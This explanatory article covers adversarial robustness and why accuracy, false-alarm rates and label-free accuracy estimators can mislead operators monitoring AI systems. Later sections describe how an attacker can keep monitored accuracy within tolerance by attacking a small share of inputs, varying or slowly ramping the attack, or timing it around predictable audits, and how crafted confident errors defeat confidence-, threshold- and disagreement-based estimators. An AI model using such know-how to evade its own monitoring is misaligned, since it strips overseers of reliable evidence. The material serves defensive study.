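# Why Accuracy and False-Alarm Rates Mislead When AI Systems Are Not Robust to Crafted Inputs

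## What do accuracy and false-positive rates tell an operator?

Accuracy and the false-positive rate are two of the figures people use to judge whether an AI system is working properly. After a hospital deploys a diagnostic model or a factory starts inspecting welds by camera, an operator, the person answerable for the system in use, has to decide whether to keep relying on its outputs. Both figures come from counting right and wrong outputs over some set of inputs, so they depend on the inputs as well as the system, and anyone who can choose the inputs can change the figures. The field that studies such interference is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes the field's subject as attacks that exploit the way these systems learn statistical patterns from data.

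### Counting alarms

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 sensor readings from a set of pumps. It computes an anomaly score for each reading and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a fixed alarm threshold. Engineers later establish that 100 of the readings came from faulty pumps and 900 from healthy ones. Counting the readings by pump condition and by whether the detector raised an alarm gives a confusion matrix.

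| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal reading | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Normal reading | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of abnormal readings that set off an alarm, here 90 / 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal readings that set off an alarm, here 45 / 900, or 5%. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 45 / 135, or 33%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 / 135, or 67%. It falls as anomalies become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

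Accuracy alone can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 90% on these readings, because 90% of them are normal. Changing the threshold shows the same problem.

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 98% | 20% | 81.8% |
| Middle | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 5% | 94.5% |
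| High | 70 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 70% | 1% | 96.1% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high triples the number of missed faults, from 10 to 30, yet accuracy goes up. The scores are the same in all three rows. Only the threshold changes, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, engineers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, called the AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal input above a random normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Joining the three points in the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97 for the pump detector. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't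 show how many false alarms the staff will face at the threshold they use.

Someone also has to decide what counts as abnormal. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe a model at the carmaker Renault that classifies photographs of rear-axle welds as compliant or not. It performs much worse when pictures are too dark, too bright or blurred, so a separate set of simple rules checks each one for these problems. LNE, an independent testing body, evaluated the rules on 11,000 images and counted an alarm as correct when the image had medium or heavy noise. Depending on the type of noise, recall ranged from 0.90 to 1.0 and precision from 0.68 to 0.79. The rules therefore missed at most a tenth of the noisy images, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. Kaakai and Raffi consider misses the more serious error in quality control,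 though they want fewer false alarms in a later version. These figures don't measure how often the model misjudges welds. If it misclassifies a weld in a sharp, well-lit photograph and the rules raise no alarm, the evaluation records a true negative.

### From a figure to a health indicator

A metric becomes a health indicator when someone tracks it over time to judge whether a system is working properly. Chen and Das (2023) argue in *AI Maintenance* that AI models, like cars, need regular inspections and continuous status monitoring. The developer measures a baseline before release, and the operator repeats the measurement on recent inputs. A large enough departure from the baseline leads to inspection, retraining or withdrawal.

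Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, turn this routine into a hypothesis test. M₀ is performance before release, M₁ is performance in use and τ is the largest drop the operator will accept. The default hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, and the operator acts when the data reject it. Suppose the pump detector has a baseline accuracy of 94.5% and τ is three percentage points. With 1,000 labelled readings in each period and a one-in-twenty risk of a needless alert, the test must allow a further margin of almost two points for chance variation. The operator would then act only if measured accuracy fell below about 89.6%, and smaller samples would lower that threshold.

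Practice is looser than this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe the usual checks as manual, sporadic and based on average performance. An average can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. If accuracy falls from 95% to 65% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy drops by 1.5 points, well within the tolerance above.

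A comparison with the baseline is informative about the system only if the inputs resemble the baseline inputs, or if they change for reasons unrelated to how the system and its monitor respond. The test treats the cases within each period as independent draws from one distribution. A new scanner or an ageing population shifts that distribution, but neither selects individual cases because the model gets them wrong. Under these conditions, a fall in accuracy is evidence of a problem, and steady accuracy is weaker evidence that there is none. Both inferences become unreliable once a person selects inputs for their effect on the output.

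The assumption is safest under nominal conditions, when inputs resemble those the developers used to build and test the system and nobody has altered them on purpose. Safety engineers use a related but more formal concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (weather, lighting, position and so on) in which a system is supposed to function. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Software can check an image's brightness or geometry against such limits, but an image that somebody has tampered with may still satisfy all of them.

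### The system under watch and the system on watch

In the runway case, the engineers monitor the AI system itself. They use runtime monitors, components that check a system in use and raise an alarm or hand over control. Some test whether the operating conditions are within the design domain. Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues add monitors that check the network's internal states or outputs for signs that this particular model is about to fail. They distinguish these from out-of-distribution detectors because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and may fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

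In the pump example, by contrast, the AI system is itself the monitor, and it tracks the health of a machine. Models that estimate a patient's risk or flag intrusions in network traffic have the same role. Vassilev and colleagues note that such detection needs very low rates of both missed anomalies and false alarms. As the threshold table shows, no threshold can achieve both if the scores of normal and abnormal inputs overlap.

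When an AI system is being monitored, an altered input changes its outputs, and with them the evidence about its performance. If the AI system is the monitor, an altered input changes its reading of a pump or a patient whose condition has not changed. On Renault's welding line, the classifier monitors welds and is itself monitored by brightness rules that check its inputs. One design principle that Kaakai and Raffi list is that a monitor should share no failure mode with the AI function it checks. A neural-network monitor trained on the same images as the system it checks may well break that rule.

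### When the true labels come late or never

Calculating any figure in the confusion matrix requires the true label of each input, such as whether a pump was faulty or a patient was ill. The developer has a labelled test set before release, but Dolin and colleagues write that labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A diagnosis, for example, may take months to confirm.

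The shortage affects some figures more than others, because staff investigate alarms but don't check silent readings. Suppose the pump operator follows up all 135 alarms and finds 90 faults and 45 false alarms. These results give the exact precision and a fair estimate of the false-positive rate. Treating all 865 silent readings as normal puts that rate at 45 / 910, or 4.9%, against the true 5%. But the results give the operator almost no information about the detection rate, because the ten missed faults are among the silent readings, and a spot check of 50 of those has a less than even chance of finding even one.

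Operators use changes in the distributions of a model's inputs and predictions as a substitute for its performance, which they cannot measure directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes the standard arrangement, in which a monitor records inputs and predictions, computes metrics from them and checks for deviations. A simple version for a single sensor is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new readings. Out-of-distribution detectors and the model's own confidence scores serve a similar purpose.

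How well a substitute works depends on what has changed. Dolin and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the right answer holds (a clinic starts to see older patients), from label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes (flu in winter), and concept drift, in which the relation itself changes while the inputs look the same. A new medical guideline can cause concept drift, and accuracy may then fall while every measure of the inputs stays flat. The inputs can also change a lot while the model stays accurate, which gives the operator a needless alert. These errors can happen without an attacker, but an attacker makes matters worse because the substitutes are calculated from the inputs and outputs, and altering the inputs can change both.

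### Crafted perturbations and other kinds of change

A crafted perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to produce a particular wrong output or reading. Many authors call it an "adversarial perturbation" and call the altered input an "adversarial example". The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. For an image x and a change δ, the condition is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Size can mean the largest change to any one pixel, the overall length of the change, or the number of pixels changed. Text has no such natural measure of size, and an attacker has to preserve the meaning while altering words or characters.

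The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge. White-box attackers know the system fully, black-box attackers can do little more than submit inputs and collect outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Knowledge of the defence also matters, because an attacker can optimise an attack against it. Such an attack is called adaptive, and one that ignores the defence is called static.

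A non-robust system is one whose outputs can be changed by perturbations that should not matter to its task. Measuring this takes more than one kind of accuracy:

- Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs on unaltered test inputs.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the system stays correct for every δ within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is always allowed.
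- Observed accuracy is what the operator measures in use, on whatever mix of altered and unaltered inputs arrives.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because there are far too many possible δ to try. Testers usually run attacks and report the accuracy that remains. Sometimes they can instead give a certified bound, a proven limit on how far performance can fall within the stated budget.

Naveed and colleagues list malicious inputs alongside noise and drifted data as kinds of out-of-distribution data. This grouping hides what matters most to an operator, how the change came about. Random noise is one draw from all the changes of its size, while an attacker can search those changes for one that fools the model. Blur on the welding line is ordinary noise, because motion causes it regardless of its effect on the classifier. But blur can also be a crafted perturbation. Vassilev and colleagues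 describe an older case in which analysts went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used no optimisation, only cropping, masking and blurring chosen to defeat the detector. Official guidance in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also lists checks on whether a system still works separately from checks on whether it is open to attack.

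Data poisoning happens earlier than a crafted perturbation, which alters only the inputs to an already trained model. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples and so changes the model itself. A backdoor combines the two methods. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, then later places that trigger in an input. Chen and Das point out that without the trigger, such a model behaves like one trained on untampered data. Its baseline accuracy, measured on ordinary test inputs before release, will therefore look normal.

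## How can a system with high test accuracy fail on slightly altered inputs?

A model can score well on a test set and still fail under attack, even if nobody has tampered with its training data. The test set measures the model's outputs on a few thousand inputs. An attacker can use any of the slightly altered inputs around them, and ordinary training does little to control the model's outputs on those.

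### An average, and an average of worst cases

Let f be a classifier and x an input with true label y, drawn at random from the population that the test set represents. Clean accuracy is

E[ 1{f(x) = y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over inputs. Robust accuracy has one more step inside the average:

E[ min 1{f(x + δ) = y} ], where the minimum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

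A single successful δ makes the minimum 0, however many others the model withstands.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, work with error rates instead of accuracies and split the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack ≤ clean error + instability

Instability is the share of inputs for which some allowed δ changes the output, whether or not the original output was correct. Clean accuracy determines the clean error but not the instability. Uesato and colleagues cite an image classifier with 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. Its clean error is 13% and its error under attack is 54%, so its instability is at least 41%, which testing on unaltered images could not have revealed. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can have any robust accuracy from 0 to 95%.

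### The linear case

The simplest model that shows how this happens is a linear classifier. It computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the largest possible shift is

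ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 0.03, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing one input then moves the score by at most 0.0003, but changing all of them in the right directions moves it by 3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.92.

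Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.03, most of the contributions cancel out. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = 0.0003 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

The crafted shift is √3,072, or about 55, times as large as a typical random one. A random draw has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of producing even a tenth of the crafted shift in the direction the attacker wants. The ratio grows with the size of the image, reaching about 388 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers. These ratios assume weights of equal size, and the ratio is smaller for a model that relies on only a few of its inputs.

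Two hypothetical classifiers show how this affects accuracy. The first uses a single input, which averages 0.25 above mid-grey in one class and 0.25 below it in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The second uses all 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. Each input averages only 0.01 above or below mid-grey and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so any one of them is nearly useless for telling the classes apart. Their combined score averages 0.31 in one class and −0.31 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.055, so the two classes' scores hardly ever overlap.

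| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | With random noise of 0.03 | With crafted changes of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong input | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| 3,072 weak inputs | About 100% | About 100% | About 0% |

The crafted shift of 0.92 is three times the second classifier's average score, so it reverses nearly every decision. The first classifier loses 0.03 from a margin of 0.25. A developer who tested both classifiers on unaltered inputs, and then with random noise, would find no difference between them.

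*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, separates natural robustness, which is resistance to ordinary corruption such as sensor noise, from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberate changes. The second classifier has plenty of natural robustness, at least against random noise, but no adversarial robustness.

### From weights to gradients

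A neural network's score is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but over short distances it behaves much like one. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. For a small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

The last term has the same form as w·δ, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning applies. The most damaging small change moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explain that this approximation often works because many models, including neural networks, are very nearly linear in their inputs. They used a small perturbation to make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, although the original and altered pictures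 look the same to a person. The approximation gets worse further from x, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Finding the worst perturbation δ exactly is intractable for most networks. An attacker can use any δ that produces the wrong output, but a tester needs the worst one to measure robust accuracy exactly. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks may therefore fall when someone finds a stronger attack.

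### Training on attacked examples

The main method for making a model more robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The developer alters a batch of training examples to fool the current version of the model, updates the parameters so that the model does better on the altered examples, and repeats this until training ends. The extra attacks make training require much more computation.

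A model can learn to resist attacks on its training images without resisting them on new ones. The classifier with 46% robust accuracy on test images had nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images. Uesato and colleagues discuss an earlier theoretical result that may explain why. In a simple setting with two classes of bell-shaped data, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for 99% robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. A dataset large enough for high clean accuracy can therefore be far too small for high robust accuracy.

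Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data, because the instability term compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the true label. In 2019, Uesato and colleagues added unlabelled images from the web and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, from 52.58% to 56.30%.

### What image classifiers score

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. It runs the same four attacks on every model and also accepts lower figures from outside testers who find a better attack. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 per colour value. Both this budget and the image size are close to those in the linear example. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255.

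| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Leader | 78.62% | 59.68% |

On CIFAR-10 the ordinary model has the higher clean accuracy, so an operator who chose between the two by test accuracy would pick the one that an attacker can defeat on every image. A model can also fail this way when its developer meant it to be robust. An older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists a 2020 defence with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is within about a tenth of a point of the current leader's, but its robust accuracy is 73 points lower.

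The same older list gives 44.04% for an influential adversarially trained model from 2018, so the field has made progress. That progress seems to have slowed, at least on this leaderboard, where Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no entry newer than 2024. He ranks a different CIFAR-10 model first, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues list that model at 73.10%. On either figure, the best model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. The leader in the table gets about 26% wrong, and about 20 of those 26 percentage points come from images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

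In the ImageNet rows, the leader beats the ordinary model on both measures, but it is also a newer and larger network, so the comparison doesn't show how robustness affects clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the 30 on ImageNet had on average 8.5 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models with the same architecture. Across the four tests he examined, the average gap between models with exactly matching architectures ranged from 4 to 14 points, although some of the CIFAR averages are based on only nine or ten models. He complains that papers on robustness rarely report this gap. Without it, a company that reads about a robust model with 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether it would lose two points or ten by using that model.

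For an operator, accuracy on unaltered inputs is a biased guide as well as an incomplete one. Of two versions of the same network, the robust one will usually score slightly lower on this test, which is the one most people run.

### Models that read images and text

Newer systems that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, uses a vision encoder called CLIP to turn an image into numbers, which a language model then processes along with the user's question. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the original LLaVA fails almost completely when images are altered within a budget of 8/255.

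Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that LLaVA with its standard encoder performed near zero under attack. Earlier defences retrained only the encoder and kept its output close to the original's so that the language model could still use it. Malik and colleagues instead took encoders adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions, and retrained the language model to work with them. Under strong attacks, this improved accuracy on visual questions by an average of 11.7% over the earlier defences. It also added 28 points on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

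Adversarial training made the standard model worse on both clean and attacked images. Malik and colleagues conclude that the ordinary encoder's visual features are too fragile for such training to build on. The weak inputs in the linear example suggest how this could happen. If a model has only weak cues, training can remove them but has no stronger ones to replace them with.

Malik and colleagues also tried a less demanding defence, applying strong random transformations to each image before the model sees it. This raised the ordinary model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. A crafted perturbation works through thousands of small changes that line up with the model's gradient, and a random transformation can disrupt that alignment. But the attack was static: the attacker knew the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. The result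 is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who prepares for the defence.

In some tests of these systems, accuracy falls but does not collapse. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA's accuracy on visual questions fell further as the attacker was allowed to change each pixel more. But it dropped by only 36.0 points even when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount, which is enough to replace the whole picture. The model could probably guess some of the remaining correct answers from the question, and a different attack might have lowered accuracy further.

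### Do real attackers make small changes?

Most of these figures assume an attacker who receives an ordinary image and changes each of its pixel values slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers rarely work this way. They found roughly the same rules for the attacker in well over fifty papers on defences. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make a change that no human could notice, and did not find a convincing one.

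Real attackers usually face other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. The cropped, masked and blurred phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe also fit this pattern.

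Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works every time. The car must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down and detectors sometimes miss intact ones.

They have two further complaints about the standard test. First, the size of δ is a poor measure of how visible a change is. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it counts as a large change under all the usual measures. Second, they doubt that anyone should want a sign detector that does worse on real signs in return for resisting tiny perturbations. Bunzel's figures suggest that this loss of clean accuracy is often substantial.

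Gilmer and colleagues accept that deliberately crafted inputs can make a performance figure useless, but they object to the choice of attacker. They describe the whole subject as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

Their own paper provides part of the reply to them, noting that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. If an attacker's options include every change within the budget, the model's worst-case accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than its robust accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy is already 0%. The leader's worst-case accuracy can be at most 73.71% against someone who may also crop, blur or repaint the image, and it may be far lower, since a model that resists changes of 8/255 won't necessarily resist cropping. A low robust accuracy therefore shows that a model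 is vulnerable to a wide range of attackers, but a high one shows that it resists only a narrow range.

This argument works only if the attacker has those options. Someone who can put stickers on a sign but can't edit the camera's output doesn't control individual pixel values, so a robust accuracy of 0% may overstate what that person can do. The risk remains, however. Goodfellow and colleagues cite experiments in which physical changes to images, made before a camera recorded them, misled a classifier. An operator has to work out who could reach the inputs, and at what point between the scene and the model, before deciding how much weight to give the robust accuracy figure.

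Worst-case tests are also useful without an attacker, because they expose a model's reliance on fragile features. The two linear classifiers were equally accurate on clean inputs and equally accurate under random noise, and only the worst-case test showed that one of them depended on thousands of barely informative inputs. Such a model could also fail if a new camera or different file compression happened to shift those inputs together. Croce and colleagues list several uses of worst-case robustness outside security, including better transfer to new tasks and models that are easier to interpret.

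Evidence on ordinary corruption only partly supports this reply. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across the blur, noise, weather and other effects in a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. One adversarially trained model on their list scores 82.82% there, against 73.46% for the ordinary model, though it is also larger and was trained on extra data. But on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, the ordinary model scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained models scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. For a camera that often works in fog and that no attacker can reach, the ordinary model would be the best choice of the four, despite having 0% robust accuracy.

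## Why does observed accuracy stop tracking the system's condition under attack?

An operator never sees clean accuracy or robust accuracy directly. Ordinary and altered inputs arrive together, and the operator scores the model on the mixture. If a share p of the inputs carry crafted perturbations, then

observed accuracy = (1 − p)·A₀ + p·A₁

where A₀ is the accuracy on unaltered inputs and A₁ the accuracy on attacked ones. Rearranging gives A₀ − p(A₀ − A₁), so an attack lowers the reading by p times the gap between the two accuracies.

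The attacker chooses p and, to a large extent, A₁. A₁ can be lower than the model's robust accuracy, because robust accuracy is an average over inputs picked at random, and an attacker can select which inputs to submit. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier stays correct on about 74% of images under attack, but an attacker who can test perturbations on a copy of it and submit only the ones that work reduces A₁ to zero.

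### One reading, several explanations

Suppose accuracy is 0.95 on unaltered inputs (A₀) and 0.05 on attacked ones (A₁), and the attacker alters one input in a hundred. Observed accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.941, which is only 0.009 below A₀ even though the model fails on 95% of the attacked inputs. With 1,000 labelled inputs, the standard error (the typical chance variation in measured accuracy) is about 0.007, so a fall of 0.009 could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is about 0.002, and the operator can tell that accuracy has dropped, but a slightly dirty lens could cause the same drop.

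Reviewing the errors by hand is of limited help because errors on unaltered inputs outnumber errors on crafted ones by about five to one. Of 10,000 inputs, the model gets 590 wrong, of which 495 are unaltered and 95 are crafted.

The formula has three unknowns, and the operator has one number. All of these situations give the same reading:

| Situation | A₀ | p | A₁ | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
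| Mild natural decline, no attack | 94.1% | 0% | – | 94.1% |
| Few inputs attacked, nearly all fail | 95% | 1% | 5% | 94.1% |
| More inputs attacked, most withstand it | 95% | 3% | 65% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary inputs get easier, heavier attack | 96% | 2% | 1% | 94.1% |

A tolerance lets the attacker alter more inputs. If Dolin and colleagues' test allows a three-point drop and the gap between A₀ and A₁ is 90 points, the attacker can alter up to 3.3% of all inputs before the true drop exceeds the tolerance.

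Observed accuracy can also favour the wrong model, as clean accuracy does with the ordinary and the leading CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench. If the attacker picks targets at random and both models perform at their robust accuracy on the attacked images, the ordinary model has the higher observed accuracy until about 1.5% of inputs are attacked, even though it fails on every attacked image. When 1% of inputs are attacked, it scores 93.8% and the leader 93.5%.

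Finally, accuracy gives every input equal weight, regardless of what is at stake. If the 100 attacked inputs are the 100 largest payments a fraud model checks that day, the observed accuracy is still 0.941.

### An attack that comes and goes

Nothing obliges the attacker to keep p constant. Here is a week with the same model, still at 95% on unaltered inputs and 5% on attacked ones:

| Day | Share of inputs attacked | Expected accuracy |
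|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0% | 95.0% |
| Tuesday | 8% | 87.8% |
| Wednesday | 1% | 94.1% |
| Thursday | 0% | 95.0% |
| Friday | 15% | 81.5% |
| Saturday | 3% | 92.3% |
| Sunday | 0% | 95.0% |

The series looks like an intermittent fault, though nobody has changed the model. An engineer who sees Friday's figure and reinstalls an earlier version that night will see accuracy rise to 92.3% and then 95.0%, and will probably conclude, wrongly, that the newer version was to blame.

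Averaging over the week smooths the series but hides the days when accuracy was low. The week's mean is 91.5%, a drop of 3.5 points. With a tolerance of three points and 7,000 labelled inputs in each period, the test raises an alert only when the measured drop reaches about 3.7 points. It would probably raise no alert here, even though one input in seven was under attack on Friday.

A patient attacker can make the accuracy figures look less alarming. If p rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, accuracy falls by 0.09 points a day, or 2.7 points in a month, much as it might with an ageing sensor. If the operator labels inputs only in the first week of each month, the attacker can wait until the second week, which is one reason to hold audits that outsiders can't predict or recognise.

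### Estimating accuracy without labels

All of this assumes the operator has labels, which often take weeks to arrive. Researchers have developed ways to estimate accuracy without them, from the model's outputs alone. Each method relies on a regularity that holds on ordinary data, but inputs crafted to make the model confidently wrong can break it.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's average confidence. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the largest of these is its confidence. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, so its average confidence over a batch equals its accuracy. Calibration tends to fail when the data change, even without an attacker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training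 Ensembles*, found that average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 35 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where it was usually too high, and by 39 points on wildlife photographs.

A crafted perturbation can make a model both wrong and more confident. In the linear example with 3,072 weak inputs, ordinary images of one class scored about 0.31, and the perturbation lowered their scores by 0.92. This put them at about −0.61, on the wrong side of zero and about twice as far from it. Such a classifier's confidence grows with distance from zero, so the attack raises average confidence while lowering accuracy.

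Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, replaces the requirement of calibration with a weaker one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Run the model on labelled validation data and count its errors, say 50 in 1,000.
2. Compute a confidence score for every validation input and set a threshold t so that exactly 50 scores lie below it.
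3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled inputs and keep t where it is.
4. Take the share of new scores below t as the estimated error rate. If 800 of 10,000 are below it, estimated accuracy is 92%.

The method works if the number of inputs below the threshold still matches the number of errors when the data change. The 50 inputs below the threshold need not be the 50 that the model got wrong. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the totals often did keep matching. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the best variant's estimate was off by 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence after recalibration. It did worse on kinds of animal or object missing from the training data, where the error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

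A crafted error that scores above the threshold t is counted as a correct output. Changing the score may not help, because with two classes an attacker who gets past one of six common scores also gets past the other five. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that the estimate depends only on how the score ranks the outputs, and that these six scores all produce the same ranking when there are two classes.

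Another way to estimate accuracy relies on disagreement between models. The operator trains a second model on the same data with different random settings, runs both on the new inputs, and uses the share of inputs on which they differ as the estimated error rate. This requires the second model to be right where the first is right and to differ from it where the first is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that the second condition is more likely to fail, because two models can make the same mistakes, which makes the accuracy estimate too high. They instead train a varied group of models, treat the inputs where most of the group disagrees with the original model as probable errors, and retrain the group to disagree more strongly on those inputs. This cut the estimation error to 1.5 points on the wildlife photographs.

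Inputs crafted against one network often fool others that learned the same task, which is called transferability. If an attack pushes a whole group of models towards the same wrong answer, the group is neither accurate nor varied enough for Chen and colleagues' guarantee to apply. In *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023) consider it valid to compare separately trained models only on data like the training data. Crafted inputs are not like that data.

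The next table applies the three methods to the running example. The assumptions are that average confidence is 95% on ordinary inputs, that two models disagree on 5% of those inputs, and that every attacked input gets 99% confidence and the same answer from both models.

| Share attacked | True accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
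| 1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

All three estimates rise while accuracy falls by 18 points. Of the three, the disagreement estimate is the most likely to recover. If the attack fools only the first model and the second gets the attacked inputs right, the estimate matches the true accuracy in every row. An operator who relies on disagreement therefore has good reason to make the second model as different from the first as possible and to keep it out of the attacker's reach.

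### How often are crafted errors confident?

The table assumes the case most favourable to the attacker. A perturbation that stops as soon as the output flips leaves the input near the decision boundary, the dividing line between two answers, where the model is unsure. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma and Papadakis, 2019) provides some evidence of this. It found that measures of a model's uncertainty were good at picking out misclassified images, including adversarial ones. The paper used these measures to choose which inputs to label, not to estimate accuracy, but an estimator like ATC also depends on the model's uncertainty. An attacker who knows about the estimator can simply keep perturbing the input after the output has flipped.

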